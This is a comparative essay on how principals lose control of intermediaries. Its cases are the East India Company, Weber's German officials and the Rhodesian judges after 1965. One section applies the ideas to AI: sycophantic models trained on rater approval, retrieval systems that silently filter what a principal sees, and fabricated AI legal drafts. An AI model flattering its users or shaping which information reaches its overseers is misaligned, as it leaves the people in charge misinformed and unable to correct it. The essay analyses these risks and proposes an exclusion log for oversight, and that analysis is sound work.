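In Bengal, delegation came after the Company had taken power. Parliament had not given the Company Bengal, but it can still be called a principal. The Company existed by royal charter, its power to make war came from the Crown, and after 1773 its governor-general held office under an act of Parliament.

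### Why Parliament could take the power back

Parliament did not control the Company closely. A letter to India and its reply took about ten months, long enough for the Company's men to start and finish a war. In 1782 the Commons called for Hastings's removal because he had imprisoned the raja of Benares. The directors agreed in August but changed their minds in October because Hastings had gained ground in a war against the Marathas. The Commons later impeached him, and the House of Lords acquitted him after a seven-year trial. The Company's armies entered Delhi despite the ban on conquest.

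The Company made nearly all the decisions in Bengal, and London could seldom prevent one in time, but Parliament could change who made them and under what rules. When the directors kept Hastings in office against the wishes of the Commons, Parliament passed the act of 1784.

Britain could assert control over the Company partly because its directors, shareholders and offices were in London, within reach of English courts. Most of its senior men in India hoped to retire to Britain with their money. Clive had to answer a parliamentary investigation into his fortune, and Hastings faced years of prosecution after he returned. The Mughal emperor could not have summoned either of them. In the same period, Britain lost its American colonies, where the leading men had their homes, land and militias in America.

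The Company also relied on Britain for loans, naval support and royal troops to fight alongside its own. Peers (2012), reviewing a history of the Company, explains that even in the late seventeenth century it could not protect its own sea routes, and that it gave up some of its independence when it turned to the Admiralty.

Parliament also had regular occasions to act. Apart from the act of 1784, its main acts on the government of India came every twenty years, in 1773, 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853, according to *Historical Introduction*. The Company could influence votes through its friends and money in Parliament, but it could not stop Parliament from meeting, so Parliament met Hobbes's test. Shah Alam could act without the Company too, as he showed by going to Delhi, but he could not enforce his decisions in Bengal.

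Parliament could remove the Company when the emperor could not, probably mainly because the Company's staff would work for the Crown. In 1858 the British government took over the Company's officials and soldiers and gave them orders through a minister in London, so it did not have to recruit a new administration for India. A government can dismiss a supplier much more easily if the supplier's people and equipment stay behind. If the emperor had revoked the diwani in 1772, the collectors and soldiers would have gone on obeying Calcutta. He had nobody to replace them, and the Company's army made it impossible for him to remove the Company.

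The politician and philosopher Edmund Burke described this double position when he opened the case against Hastings in 1788. He said the Company ought to be considered "a subordinate sovereign power", sovereign over what it governed but subordinate to the source of its trust. The phrase makes sense as a description of two relationships. The Company was sovereign in relation to the emperor, who could neither direct nor remove it. It remained Parliament's agent, although it often did as it liked, because Parliament could rewrite its powers and eventually take them away.

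### Stern's objection to the story of drift

In 1833 Thomas Babington Macaulay, a Company employee and later a famous historian, called it "strange, very strange" that a society of traders should have charge of an empire. People who share his surprise tend to say that the traders came to govern without meaning to, because they took on tax collection and then found that they could not do it without courts and an army.

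Stern (2011) rejects this account in *The Company-State*, arguing that the Company was a political body long before Plassey. It could raise its own forces from 1661 and mint money from 1677. In 1687 it gave Madras a mayor and twelve aldermen, and its officials there decided who could carry an umbrella. By the end of that decade it had put down a rebellion in Bombay and was at war with Siam and the nawab of Bengal. The directors wrote to Bombay in 1689 that revenue must concern them as much as trade, because without it they were only "a great number of Interlopers", their word for unlicensed traders.

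This evidence makes it hard to maintain that the Company became a government by accident. Its directors had wanted revenue and jurisdiction for eighty years before they got them on a large scale, and they already knew how to run courts and levy taxes. But Stern's argument concerns the Company's intentions and institutions, and "drift" may still describe how its principals gradually lost control, even though the Company had long sought it. Shah Alam accepted protection and an income from the army that had beaten his side. Parliament spent six years discussing how to share the profits before it legislated for the government of Bengal, and it took forty more to declare who was sovereign there.

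Stern also does not explain why the Company succeeded in 1765 and not earlier. It was already a political body when it fought the Mughals in the 1680s, but it lost, and in 1690 it had to pay a fine and ask the emperor Aurangzeb for pardon. By 1765 the empire had broken up and the Company had a much stronger army, so political ambition alone cannot explain its later success.

Srivastava agrees that the ambition was old. Using the records of 16,740 Company meetings between 1678 and 1795, she argues that the directors treated their authority as a privilege delegated by Crown and Parliament until the conquest of Bengal, and afterwards claimed it as a right of their own. In 1698 they had petitioned Parliament to protect their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but in the 1770s they spoke only of rights.

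This small change of wording is weak evidence for so large a conclusion. Discussion of the Company's rights peaked in 1773, when Parliament was about to restrict them, so the directors may simply have been defending themselves. They also made their claim in a petition to Parliament, basing it on the charter and "the Law of the Land", but sent no such petition to the emperor when they stopped his tribute.

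## Weber on the officials of imperial Germany

The East India Company paid its soldiers out of taxes it collected itself. The officials of the German Empire owned neither their offices nor the money that passed through them, and they lived on salaries the state could stop. Yet Max Weber, who came from a family of officials and admired their work, argued during the First World War that they ruled Germany. He also argued that people can be indispensable and still have no power, which is a strong argument against his own conclusion.

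### Salaries, files and fixed duties

Weber's fullest account of bureaucracy is in *Economy and Society*, which his widow Marianne published in 1921/22. As Sager and Rosser (2021) explain in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, Weber was describing an ideal type, a simplified model that real administrations match to different degrees.

The chapter, which *Theoretical Genealogies* reprints in abridged form, begins with fixed competence, meaning that rules assign each office its duties and limit the orders it may give and the force it may use. The offices form a hierarchy in which higher ones supervise lower ones and citizens can appeal upwards. Officials work from written files and preserve them. They have specialised training, apply general rules, and normally hold their posts for life as a full-time career with a salary and a pension.

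Such offices are a historical exception. In the passage in Hurst's (2019) *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology*, Weber notes that earlier rulers carried out their most important measures through companions and court servants, and defined their powers case by case. A king could easily take a task back from a courtier. In a developed public administration, Weber says, a higher office is not usually authorized simply to take over a lower one's work. Bodin thought a true sovereign could always intervene in work he had delegated, and fixed competence makes that harder.

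But salaried officials are much easier to command than agents who profit directly from their offices. Weber describes rulers who let an official collect taxes, hand over a fixed sum and keep the surplus. He regards this as a departure from bureaucracy, because the official then has a property right in the office and obeys less strictly. The Company made this kind of bargain with the Mughal emperor, paying him 26 lakhs a year and keeping the rest. In theory, a German tax official was a very obedient agent, because if he stopped obeying he would lose his income and his access to the files, and he could not keep the taxes.

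### The amateur and the specialists

Weber thought the political master of a trained administration is always in the position of a "dilettante facing the expert", whether that master is a king, a parliament or a people that can hold referendums and remove officials.

Weber explained how this works in *Parlament und Regierung im neugeordneten Deutschland* (May 1918), a long essay on German politics that grew out of newspaper articles from 1917. An English translation is in his *Political Writings*. Officials have technical knowledge from their training and what Weber calls official information, the facts about particular cases that they learn through their work. A minister who distrusts the department's economists can ask a professor for a second opinion, but the professor can learn what the district offices reported last month only if the department hands over the reports.

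Officials increase this advantage by keeping the information secret. Weber accepted that diplomats and soldiers need some secrecy, but he thought officials extended it far beyond those fields to protect themselves from control. Superiors who know the work can check their subordinates, but nobody outside the administration can check the top officials in the same way, although they handle the most political questions.

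Weber's example of a ruler defeated by his officials is Frederick the Great, king of Prussia, who issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom. According to *Economy and Society*, the officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. Weber thought an absolute monarch was in some ways weaker against his officials than a constitutional one, because a constitutional monarch can learn from public criticism of the administration, while an absolute monarch hears only from the officials.

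Rulers have found ways to reduce the disadvantage. The Shah of Persia ordered his telegraph officials to bypass the local authorities and report events in the provinces directly to him. European princes set up councils in which experts had to answer one another. Hard work can also help, as it did for Eugen Richter, a member of the Reichstag, the German parliament. He knew the budget so well that he could trace the war minister's spending down to the last canteen, and Weber had heard officials in that ministry admire him for it. An amateur can therefore catch up on a subject if he has the figures and the time, but few politicians can do so for more than one department.

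### Germany after Bismarck

Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who had dominated German politics since the empire's founding, resigned in 1890. Weber argued that Bismarck had tolerated no independent politicians among his ministers and had deliberately weakened parliament, leaving only career officials to succeed him.

Weber thought imperial Germany's officials were excellent at their jobs but unsuited to leading a country. In his view, an official who receives an order he thinks wrong should object and then, if his superior insists, carry it out as if he agreed with it, while a politician in the same position should threaten to resign. Since 1890 Germany had been led by people trained to act as officials, and Weber blamed this for the failures of its foreign policy.

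The Kaiser could dismiss a chancellor whenever he liked, and he could easily believe that he governed in person. In Weber's view, he mainly shielded officials who exercised power in his name without answering to anyone. To check on one official, he depended on reports from others.

The Reichstag could refuse to pass laws or budgets, but it could not choose the ministers. The constitution barred anyone from sitting in both the Reichstag and the Bundesrat, the council of the German states, to which leading members of the government belonged. A party leader who took high office therefore had to give up his seat, and usually lost his hold on the party. Weber used the term "negative politics" for what the Reichstag could still do, which was to complain, amend and refuse.

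When Weber wrote that real rule lay with the officials, he meant the everyday management of the administration. They had effective authority over the many decisions that neither the Kaiser nor the Reichstag ever examined. Weber's phrase does not show that they could have prevailed if either had objected. The officials did not have the final say over the budget, and any of them could be removed.

### A right to see the files

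Weber's remedy was a parliamentary right of inquiry. Reichstag committees would have the power to summon officials, question experts and witnesses under oath, demand files and inspect places themselves. The main purpose was to let them get the facts without depending on an official's goodwill.

Weber did not expect parliamentary committees to demand the files often, because department heads who knew that a committee could do so would usually give a proper account beforehand. He took the British parliament as his model and credited its committees with the integrity of British officials and the political education of the public. He did not want politicians to replace the experts. A permanent official would always know more about the department's business than the minister, in England as in Germany, and Weber thought this was right, provided that the official did not also set the political goals.

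Weber also wanted a minority of members to be able to start an inquiry, since a majority that supports the ministers has little reason to investigate them. Article 34 of the republican constitution of 1919 gave this right to one fifth of the members, who could also ask a committee to hear particular evidence. According to *Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities* (2002), no other European parliamentary system had an equivalent.

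A right of inquiry deals with secrecy better than with expertise. Committee members still have to understand the files, and to suspect something before they know which files to request. Most inquiries also start after the damage is done, so they help the principal punish and reform more than they help it stop a decision in time.

### Why the slaves did not rule

Weber considered an established bureaucracy one of the hardest social structures to destroy. If it stops working, chaos follows, and citizens cannot improvise a replacement. This is a strong form of practical irreversibility, but it does not by itself show that the officials are in charge.

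In *Economy and Society*, Weber wrote that the growing indispensability of millions of officials does not determine how much power they have, any more than the workers' indispensability determines theirs. If it did, slaves would have held power wherever they did the work and free people considered labour degrading. He was arguing partly with socialists who expected the workers' economic importance to bring them to power. In a 1906 letter to the sociologist Robert Michels, he listed medieval peasants and the slaves of the American South as people who had been absolutely indispensable, and said that being indispensable in the economy means "nothing, absolutely nothing" for a class's power.

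Indispensable people can gain power only if they can stop work together and hold out longer than those who need them. Slave owners used force to prevent this. Weber's officials faced a gentler obstacle, since each depended on his salary and could not stop the administration alone. Weber saw the same dependence in the Russian army of 1917. Most soldiers did not want to go on fighting, but the men who controlled their food and supplies used that control to force them into the trenches.

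Weber also argues that a bureaucracy will work for anyone who gains control of it. Unlike feudal retainers, who are loyal to a person, officials are loyal to the purposes of their office. An enemy who occupies a country therefore needs to replace only the people at the top, and the rest carry on because everyone, including the enemy, needs them to. Bismarck had made his ministers completely dependent on him, and was surprised when they calmly continued their work after he resigned.

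In his 1918 essay, Weber writes of the officials' "growing indispensability and hence increasing power", although he had ridiculed that inference in his letter to Michels. The two passages are compatible only if something about the officials' position connects indispensability with power. The best candidate is information. A plantation owner could see whether his slaves had picked the cotton, but a minister learns what the department has done mainly from the department itself.

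Independent wealth can also make officials powerful. In 1899 some Prussian officials from the landowning nobility, who also sat in parliament, voted against a canal that the Kaiser had ordered them to support. He could only suspend them temporarily. Weber thought that officials could permanently frustrate a monarch only if they belonged to a class whose support he needed. A monarch could easily replace most other officials, because there were always candidates waiting for promotion.

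### November 1918

The German revolution tested this argument six months after the essay appeared. On 9 November 1918, as the revolution reached Berlin, the chancellor, Prince Max of Baden, announced the Kaiser's abdication and handed his own office to Friedrich Ebert, the leader of the Social Democrats. The constitution gave a chancellor no power to do this. Ebert immediately appealed to the officials to stay at their posts, even if they found it hard to work with the new men, and the great majority stayed.

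The new government, a council of six socialists, left many of the old department heads in place as technical assistants and appointed party members to watch them. The officials kept running the railways and distributing food. In January 1919 they administered the first national election in which German women voted.

This fits Weber's prediction well. Many senior officials were monarchists, and they worked for a government they would never have chosen. But the same facts could also be read as showing that the officials went on governing under new ministers. Ebert kept them because he could not feed the cities or bring the army home without them, and the constitution of 1919 declared their acquired rights inviolable. To decide between these readings, we would need cases in which the new ministers wanted something and the officials did not. The election is some evidence for obedience, because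 many of the officials who administered it disliked the republic it helped to establish.

The officials behaved differently in March 1920, when troops occupied the government district in Berlin and the nationalist Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Many senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank refused to give him money, and the trade unions called a general strike. Kapp gave up after four days.

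Kapp had replaced the people at the top, roughly as Weber's occupying enemy does. Weber could reply that Kapp never really gained control of the administration. But then the claim that a bureaucracy works for anyone who controls it is close to a tautology, because we learn who controls it only by seeing whom it works for.

### Three episodes at the Chinese court

Niu's *The Chancellor Trap* applies a similar mechanism to AI. Niu identifies three points at which an intermediary can gain power and illustrates each with an episode from Chinese history.

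Zhao Gao's test with the deer made it safer for officials at the Qin court to report falsely than accurately. Niu compares this with training language models on human ratings. If the raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, even with their mistakes. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the officials who said "horse" were contradicting the emperor to please his chancellor, whereas a sycophantic model flatters the person it is supposed to inform. Both leave the person in charge badly informed, but only the Qin case involves an intermediary building his own following.

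The second episode concerns routing, or control over which documents reach the ruler and when. After the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to send military orders faster than the civil service could. These messengers gradually acquired the authority to put some reports forward and hold others back. They could influence decisions without forging anything, because a report of famine could not affect the decision to approve a campaign if it arrived after the emperor had made it.

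Niu sees the modern equivalent in systems that search a collection of documents before a language model writes an answer. The software represents the question and each document as a list of numbers and measures how similar they are. It passes only the closest matches to the model, and the user does not see what it left out.

The third is drafting. The first Ming emperor abolished the office of prime minister in 1380 to concentrate power in his own hands, and soon had more paperwork than he could handle. Grand secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve it, in red ink, but according to the dynasty's official history, he approved whatever they proposed. Niu's modern example is a lawyer who in 2023 submitted a brief citing precedents ChatGPT had invented. The draft looked professional, and checking it would have taken much more effort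 than signing it.

Routing is the hardest of the three for a principal to correct. An emperor can recognise a deer and read a draft before he approves it, but he cannot ask for a report he does not know exists. Constant approval of drafts also does not show who is deciding, because secretaries who want to keep their jobs will propose what they expect the emperor to accept.

The Tang case has a different complication, because the eunuchs of the later Tang also commanded the palace army and killed some emperors. Control of the documents may have helped them gain that command, but once they had the army, the documents no longer explain much about why emperors could not remove them.

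### Fewer failures or fewer reports

Niu finds fewer visible AI failures where administration is more digital, using data from ten advanced democracies. A country counts as having a visible failure in a given year if the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported cases, contains any incident for it. The United Nations' Online Service Index, which scores government services from 0 to 1, is the measure of digital administration. Niu compares each country with itself over time, allows for a steady yearly trend, and uses the previous year's score to predict incidents.

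A 0.1 rise in the index was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance of any recorded incident. The standard error is about five points, so with only ten countries the result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. A second model, limited to the six countries that had years both with and without incidents, shows an effect in the same direction that is just significant at the 5% level. Niu found no clear relation between the index and incidents per inhabitant. Countries with a rising score for education and skills later tended to have larger AI workforces, though this estimate is also significant only at the 10% level.

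Niu suspects that these administrations handle failures out of sight, but concedes that the data cannot rule out the simpler explanation that they have fewer failures. The United Nations publishes the index only every two years, so the 80 observations contain fewer independent readings than they seem to. The database also covers failures at private companies, and it is not obvious how better online government services would keep a company's faulty product out of the newspapers. The result for incidents per inhabitant is also a problem, because one would expect that number to fall too if digital administrations were preventing or hiding many failures. Niu presents it as an estimate for cases where an incident is already visible, but it uses the same 80 observations as the first model.

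Niu's stronger evidence comes from two scandals in highly digital states, the Australian Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials could in theory review each file, but in practice a flagged family had little chance of clearing itself. In 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the result an unprecedented injustice. These cases show that serious harm can occur without appearing in the record, but Niu chose them because the harm had come to light, so they are little help in estimating how often this happens.

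A researcher could compare the public record with internal error logs, complaints and audits from the same offices. If the internal errors fell along with the public ones, the administration would really be safer, but if they stayed high, Niu would be right.

Whether anyone can make that comparison depends on how governments build their systems. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that AI can make an administration more transparent by keeping complete, searchable records of its decisions. In their view, AI need not make responsibility disappear, and bad design is at fault when it does. But they warn that nothing guarantees such records, and that a government that relies on one supplier's system may become vulnerable to blackmail.

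Niu's main proposal resembles Weber's right of inquiry. For important decisions, a system would have to list the documents it found but excluded, with the reason for each exclusion, so that a reviewer could look for patterns. This would solve part of the problem Weber's committees faced, because reviewers would not have to guess which files had been excluded, but it would not help with documents the search never found.

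### Influence that meets no resistance

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his will "despite resistance". An open dispute is a good test of power in this sense. If Weber's account is right, Frederick's officials had more power over serfdom than he did.

The definition works less well for the advantage Weber attributed to experts, because an official who controls the files can avoid a dispute. Suppose a department prefers an expensive computer system and leaves a cheaper one out of its report. The minister, unaware of the cheaper system, approves the purchase. The department has effective authority over that decision, but it may last only until a rival supplier writes to the minister. If the minister then orders the cheaper system and gets it, the department had influence, but the minister still ruled.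 If the department buys the expensive system anyway and no one can stop it, its power no longer depends on keeping the minister ignorant.

Neither the officials' expertise nor Germany's need for them can explain why they worked for Ebert in November 1918 but refused to work for Kapp in March 1920, since both were as great in 1920 as in 1918. Ebert had received his office from the previous chancellor, and no rival government was giving orders. When Kapp took Berlin, the elected ministers had escaped and still claimed the officials' obedience. The officials' views about who was entitled to command them may not be the whole explanation, because the general strike may also have strengthened their resolve.

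## Hart and the Rhodesian judges

Judges in the British colony of Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, took almost three years to decide whom they worked for after their government broke away from Britain in November 1965, and they explained themselves in long written judgments. German officials had taken four days in 1920 to make clear that they would not work for Kapp. H. L. A. Hart had argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a legal system cannot exist unless its officials agree on the answer to that kind of question.

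### Rules about rules

Hart was arguing against an older theory, associated with the English jurist John Austin, that laws are the orders of a sovereign whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, the central chapter of his book, Hart objects that obedience describes what citizens do but not what legislators and judges do. Legislators who ignore the procedure for passing a bill fail to make a law, but they usually have not disobeyed anyone.

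Hart therefore distinguishes primary rules, which tell people what they must or must not do, from secondary rules, which are about the primary ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* lists three kinds of secondary rule: the rule of recognition, by which officials identify law; rules of change, which let people add and repeal rules; and rules of adjudication, which set out how to decide whether someone has broken a rule.

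Suppose a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council is valid because a minister's order gave the council power to make it. The order is valid because a statute authorised the minister to issue it, and the statute is valid because the Queen in Parliament enacted it. No further rule validates the rule that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. Hart compares this ultimate rule to the metal bar in Paris, which nobody could prove was the correct length because it then defined the metre. The rule exists only because courts and officials use it, and an observer can check whether they do.

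Officials rarely state the rule. They show they accept it by treating it as a standard for themselves and their colleagues and criticising departures as mistakes. Hart calls this attitude the internal point of view. People who obey only out of fear do not share it. This attitude is harder to attribute to an AI system than mere compliance is.

Hart concludes that a legal system has two minimum conditions. People must generally obey the valid rules, from whatever motive, and officials must accept the secondary rules as common public standards. In an extreme case only the officials would take the internal point of view. Hart says such a society might be "deplorably sheeplike" and its sheep might end up in the slaughterhouse, but it would still have a legal system.

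### How a colony's law gets a local root

Hart's theory also explains how a colony can become independent without changing a word of its constitution. At first its courts accept that the parliament in London can make law for the colony, but later they stop accepting this. The constitution may still be printed in a British statute, but it is now law because local officials treat it as law. Hart says that the system has acquired a "local root". Whether Britain consented to the change or lost a war over it, the main evidence is that the colony's courts no longer treat the acts of a foreign legislature as a source of law.

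British courts may still hold that Britain can legislate for the territory. Hart sees no contradiction in this. Two legal systems then exist in fact, although it is correct in English law to say that there is only one.

Such a change may have no clear date. Gardner explains in *Hart, H.L.A. (1907-92)* that officials, mainly judges, make the rule of recognition through their accumulated acts. They think they are only applying it, but they gradually and accidentally develop it.

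### Two governments giving the same order

Britain annexed Southern Rhodesia in 1923 and gave it an elected legislature, which the white minority dominated. By convention, the British parliament did not legislate on the colony's internal affairs without its government's consent. Rhodesian ministers therefore held most of the effective authority long before they declared independence in 1965.

On 11 November 1965 Prime Minister Ian Smith and his colleagues declared independence and issued a new constitution. The governor, Sir Humphrey Gibbs, announced the same day that the Queen had dismissed them. He asked citizens not to further the aims of the illegal authorities, but told them otherwise to maintain order and carry on with their normal tasks. He said this applied equally to the judges, the armed services, the police and the public service.

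Within a week the British parliament had passed an act reasserting its responsibility for Rhodesia. The act allowed the government to legislate by Order in Council, and one such order made the new constitution void, barred the Rhodesian legislature from making laws, and let a minister in London exercise every executive power in the colony. Britain did not use these powers. By mid-1968 it had issued 38 orders affecting Rhodesia, but none under the general power to make laws for the colony's peace, order and good government.

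Smith, the legislature and the officials carried on as before. We can infer little from this about whom the officials recognised, because both governments wanted them at work. A policeman who reported for duty on 12 November was obeying both the governor and Smith. In a later judgment of the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for British colonies, Lord Reid remarked that nobody could tell how far the calm was due to the governor's message and how far to support for the new regime. To find out whom the officials recognised, we need a case in which the two governments wanted different things from them.

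### Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke

Daniel Madzimbamuto had spent most of the years since 1959 in detention or confined to a restricted area. Five days before the declaration of independence, the minister of justice, Desmond Lardner-Burke, lawfully ordered his detention under a state of emergency. The emergency would lapse after three months unless the legislature extended it, and after the declaration Britain forbade the legislature to meet. When the emergency lapsed in February 1966, Smith's government issued new emergency regulations under its own constitution and kept Madzimbamuto in prison. His wife asked the High Court to declare the detention unlawful.

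In September 1966 two judges, Lewis and Goldin, held that neither the new constitution nor the government was lawful. But the government was the only effective one, so to avoid chaos they would uphold any measures a lawful government could have taken to keep order under the 1961 constitution. They allowed the detention to continue.

Five appeal judges ruled in January 1968. Chief Justice Beadle, with Jarvis largely agreeing, held that the government was in full control and likely to remain so, but not yet firmly enough established to be lawful. In the meantime, he held, it could do anything its predecessor could have done under the 1961 constitution. Quénet and Macdonald thought the government was already lawful for purposes within Rhodesia. Macdonald argued that people owe obedience to whoever holds sovereign power "for the time being".

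Fieldsend disagreed with all four. He said that a court created by a written constitution had no jurisdiction to recognise a government appointed outside that constitution. He would uphold an act of the regime only if it was necessary for the ordinary running of the country, did not defeat citizens' rights under the 1961 constitution, and did not help the usurpers.

Madzimbamuto's wife won this appeal on a narrow point. The new regulation under which the minister had detained her husband went further than the 1961 constitution allowed, so the court struck it down. The minister immediately issued another order under an older regulation, and Madzimbamuto never left prison. Still, the judges had tested a minister's act against the old constitution, and he had responded with a new order when he could have ignored their ruling.

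The two governments clashed more seriously in March over three men whom Rhodesian courts had condemned to death. The Queen reprieved them. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Salisbury Awaits Execution Hour*, Beadle rejected pleas based on the reprieve, calling the Queen "quite powerless in this matter", and said that British legislation for Rhodesia since the declaration had no validity there. The Rhodesian government executed the men on 6 March. Hansard records that the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, asked the Commons to condemn the executions.

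Fieldsend resigned after the regime had also said it would not recognise appeals to the Privy Council. He wrote that staying would mean accepting that the old constitution was no longer "the source of authority of the court". Censors removed the news from a Salisbury morning paper, which appeared with nearly the whole top half of its front page blank.

### The view from London

The Privy Council heard the appeal of Madzimbamuto's wife anyway and decided it in July 1968, by four to one. Lord Reid held for the majority that the British Parliament had acquired full sovereignty over Rhodesia in 1923 and had never given up any of it. The convention against legislating for the colony was politically important but could not limit Parliament's legal power.

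Lord Reid accepted that a usurper can become a lawful ruler. Courts in Pakistan in 1958 and Uganda in 1966 had accepted governments that took power unconstitutionally, and he did not dispute the results. But those governments had no rivals, while Britain was still trying to regain control of Rhodesia. Calling Smith the lawful ruler would imply that Britain was opposing the lawful ruler by asserting its lawful right.

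Lord Reid also rejected the argument from necessity. He thought there might be a general principle allowing courts to uphold a usurper's acts for the sake of order, but that no such principle could override an act of Parliament. After the 1965 order, nobody in Rhodesia could make valid law, however badly the country needed it, so the emergency regulations had no legal effect.

Lord Pearce, dissenting, agreed that Britain was sovereign and the regime unlawful, but he adopted Fieldsend's three conditions and thought the detention met them. He relied heavily on the governor's message telling officials to carry on. He reasoned that the public service could not have lasted more than a few weeks without instructions from the top, so Britain must have expected officials to follow many orders from dismissed ministers. Britain had also left the regime to pay the judges, and in 1967 it had appointed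 one of them, Quénet, as acting chief justice. Lord Pearce wrote of the wide gap between Parliament's "omnipotence in theory and impotence in fact".

Hahlo, in *The Privy Council and the Gentle Revolution*, calls the majority's logic unassailable but its conclusion meaningless in practice. A Salisbury shopkeeper with a burglar in the shop could get help from Smith's police but not from Britain. Hahlo also thinks the Privy Council applied the wrong law, because it answered as a British court would instead of asking what a Rhodesian court sitting in Rhodesia ought to decide. In Hart's terms, Lord Reid's ruling was correct in English law, but it could not establish which rules Rhodesian officials used.

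### When the judges changed sides

The order to release Madzimbamuto reached Salisbury early in August. According to Press' *Rhodesian Judges In A Dilemma* (1968), lawyers there expected that judges who ignored it would have to resign and perhaps take new appointments, swearing loyalty to the Rhodesian state. Meanwhile, the High Court was trying 32 men as terrorists, and their lawyers argued that it could not convict anybody under laws made by an illegal government. The court suspended its other criminal cases to settle the point.

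On 9 August the trial judge, Davies, ruled that his court no longer sat under the 1961 constitution and that the Privy Council could not bind it. NZPA-Reuter's *Court "Not Bound" By Privy Council* reported his view that the court now drew its authority from the 1965 constitution. The appeal judges agreed on 13 September in *R v. Ndhlovu and Others* (1968). Press' *Rhodesian High Court's Ruling On Constitution* (1968) reported that they dismissed the 32 men's appeals and held that Smith's government was the only lawful one and the 1965 constitution the only one in force. Another judge, Young, also resigned over the rejection of the Privy Council.

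September is the best date for when Hart's test first gives a new result. In January, most of the appeal judges still regarded themselves as a court of the 1961 constitution and used it to strike down a regulation. By September, they shared a single standard that did not refer to Britain. Davies's ruling is weaker evidence, because one trial judge cannot establish a common practice and an appeal court could have reversed him.

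An earlier date is defensible. Even in their first ruling, the judges gave no practical effect to Britain's 1965 legislation, and disregard for a foreign legislature is Hart's main sign that a legal system has a local root. The editors of Hart's third edition point out that he sometimes describes the rule of recognition as a practice of officials in general and sometimes as a practice of judges. If soldiers, police and tax collectors count equally, sovereignty had probably passed to Smith's government well before the judges said so. Smith fully controlled enforcement from the first day, as nobody in the prison would have released Madzimbamuto on London's orders.

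The Privy Council seems to have hastened the change. The appeal judges said in September that the Council's ruling had made it legally impossible to remain a judge under the 1961 constitution without at least acquiescing in breaches of the British order. Leaving might cause chaos, and they thought they could stay only if the government was lawful. Lord Pearce's approach would have let them keep upholding some of the regime's acts while denying that the regime was lawful.

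Beadle maintained that judges only declare the law and play no part in a struggle for power. Hahlo agrees, and argues that a judge in a breakaway country must apply the law as it is. Hart's theory makes this hard to accept, because if the law depends partly on what judges treat as law, declaring something to be law helps to make it law. Macdonald came close to admitting this when he said that only uncertainty about the High Court's attitude had cast doubt on the government's status. But the judges' power was limited. If they had all refused to recognise the government, Smith could have appointed replacements, as Lord Pearce noticed, and the police would probably have obeyed the new judges.

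### Kelsen and effectiveness

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen offered a different test. In a passage that Hahlo quotes, he says that a legal order is valid if its norms are "by and large effective", meaning that people apply and obey them. Kelsen treats effectiveness as a condition of validity, but not as the reason law binds anyone. For that, he thinks lawyers have to presuppose a basic norm that people ought to obey the constitution.

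Hart thought that this presupposition added nothing. If courts identify law by the criteria in a constitution, they are already using the constitution and do not need a further rule requiring them to follow it. He also tied validity less closely to effectiveness. Discussing what is valid under a system that nobody follows is usually pointless, but not meaningless. A Russian exile who claimed a family estate under the Tsar's inheritance law was making a claim that everyone could understand.

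Under Kelsen's test, Rhodesia had a new legal order as soon as people were generally following the regime's rules, possibly early in 1966. The test did not require judges to recognize the regime first, although their applying the law is part of what makes it effective. Pakistan's chief justice used similar reasoning in 1958, when he called "the efficacy of the change" the essential condition for deciding whether a constitution had been annulled. The Rhodesian appeal judges used the same idea in September 1968.

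The regime's effectiveness does not explain the timing of the judges' decision very well. In January, Beadle had found the regime in control but not firmly established. Eight months later, it controlled much the same country with much the same forces, and the most important new event was a judgment against it in London. The judges described their decision as a finding of fact, although the facts that had changed most concerned their own position.

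### Recognition at home and abroad

No foreign government recognised Rhodesia as a state, but this did not affect whether it met Hart's two conditions, which concern only a country's own people and officials. Shah Alam had been in the opposite position. Other people still respected his title, but no official in Bengal took his orders.

Foreign recognition did affect whether a Rhodesian official's decision had legal force in other countries. Hahlo found it hard to imagine that a British court would refuse to recognise a Rhodesian divorce because the regime had appointed the judge. An English court soon refused on that ground in Adams v Adams, which left the couple divorced in Rhodesia but still married in England. *De Facto Officials and "Usurpers"* describes the case as carrying the Privy Council's view a step further.

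Other countries' courts could be more flexible. The US Supreme Court held after the Civil War that the rebel states' ordinary laws on matters such as marriage and inheritance had generally been valid, even though their governments had been unlawful. When Britain asked German courts to seize banknotes that a German firm had printed for Rhodesia, the Frankfurt appeal court apparently took a similar approach, giving effect to measures needed for normal administration. The lawyer L. C. Green, who studied that dispute, concluded that other states might gradually accept the situation as a matter of necessity and treat a regime's acts as valid for years without ever recognising the regime.

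### Who decides who is an official?

Critics have long suspected that Hart's theory is circular. It holds that something is law only if the rule of recognition identifies it as law, and that this rule exists only if officials practise it. But if people are officials only because the law gives them their offices, we have to know the law before we can identify the officials whose practice determines it.

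The usual reply is to identify officials by what they do. An observer who knows no local law can still see who people bring their disputes to and whose rulings others carry out. If these officials share a standard for deciding what counts as law, that standard is the rule of recognition. A related reply is that the first judges or rulers of a new system need no legal office. They start to act on a common standard, and once others follow it, the standard confers offices on them and their successors.

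These replies can be applied to Rhodesia, which had two candidates for the same office. Under English law Gibbs was still governor, but Smith's constitution gave the governor's functions to Clifford Dupont as Officer Administering the Government. Asking which of them the law appointed only raises the question of whose law applied. But one of the condemned men, whom the Queen had already reprieved, still asked Dupont for mercy because the prison would follow Dupont's decision and not hers. The judges were easier to identify because each side had asked them to stay, and Smith had not yet made them swear allegiance to his constitution.

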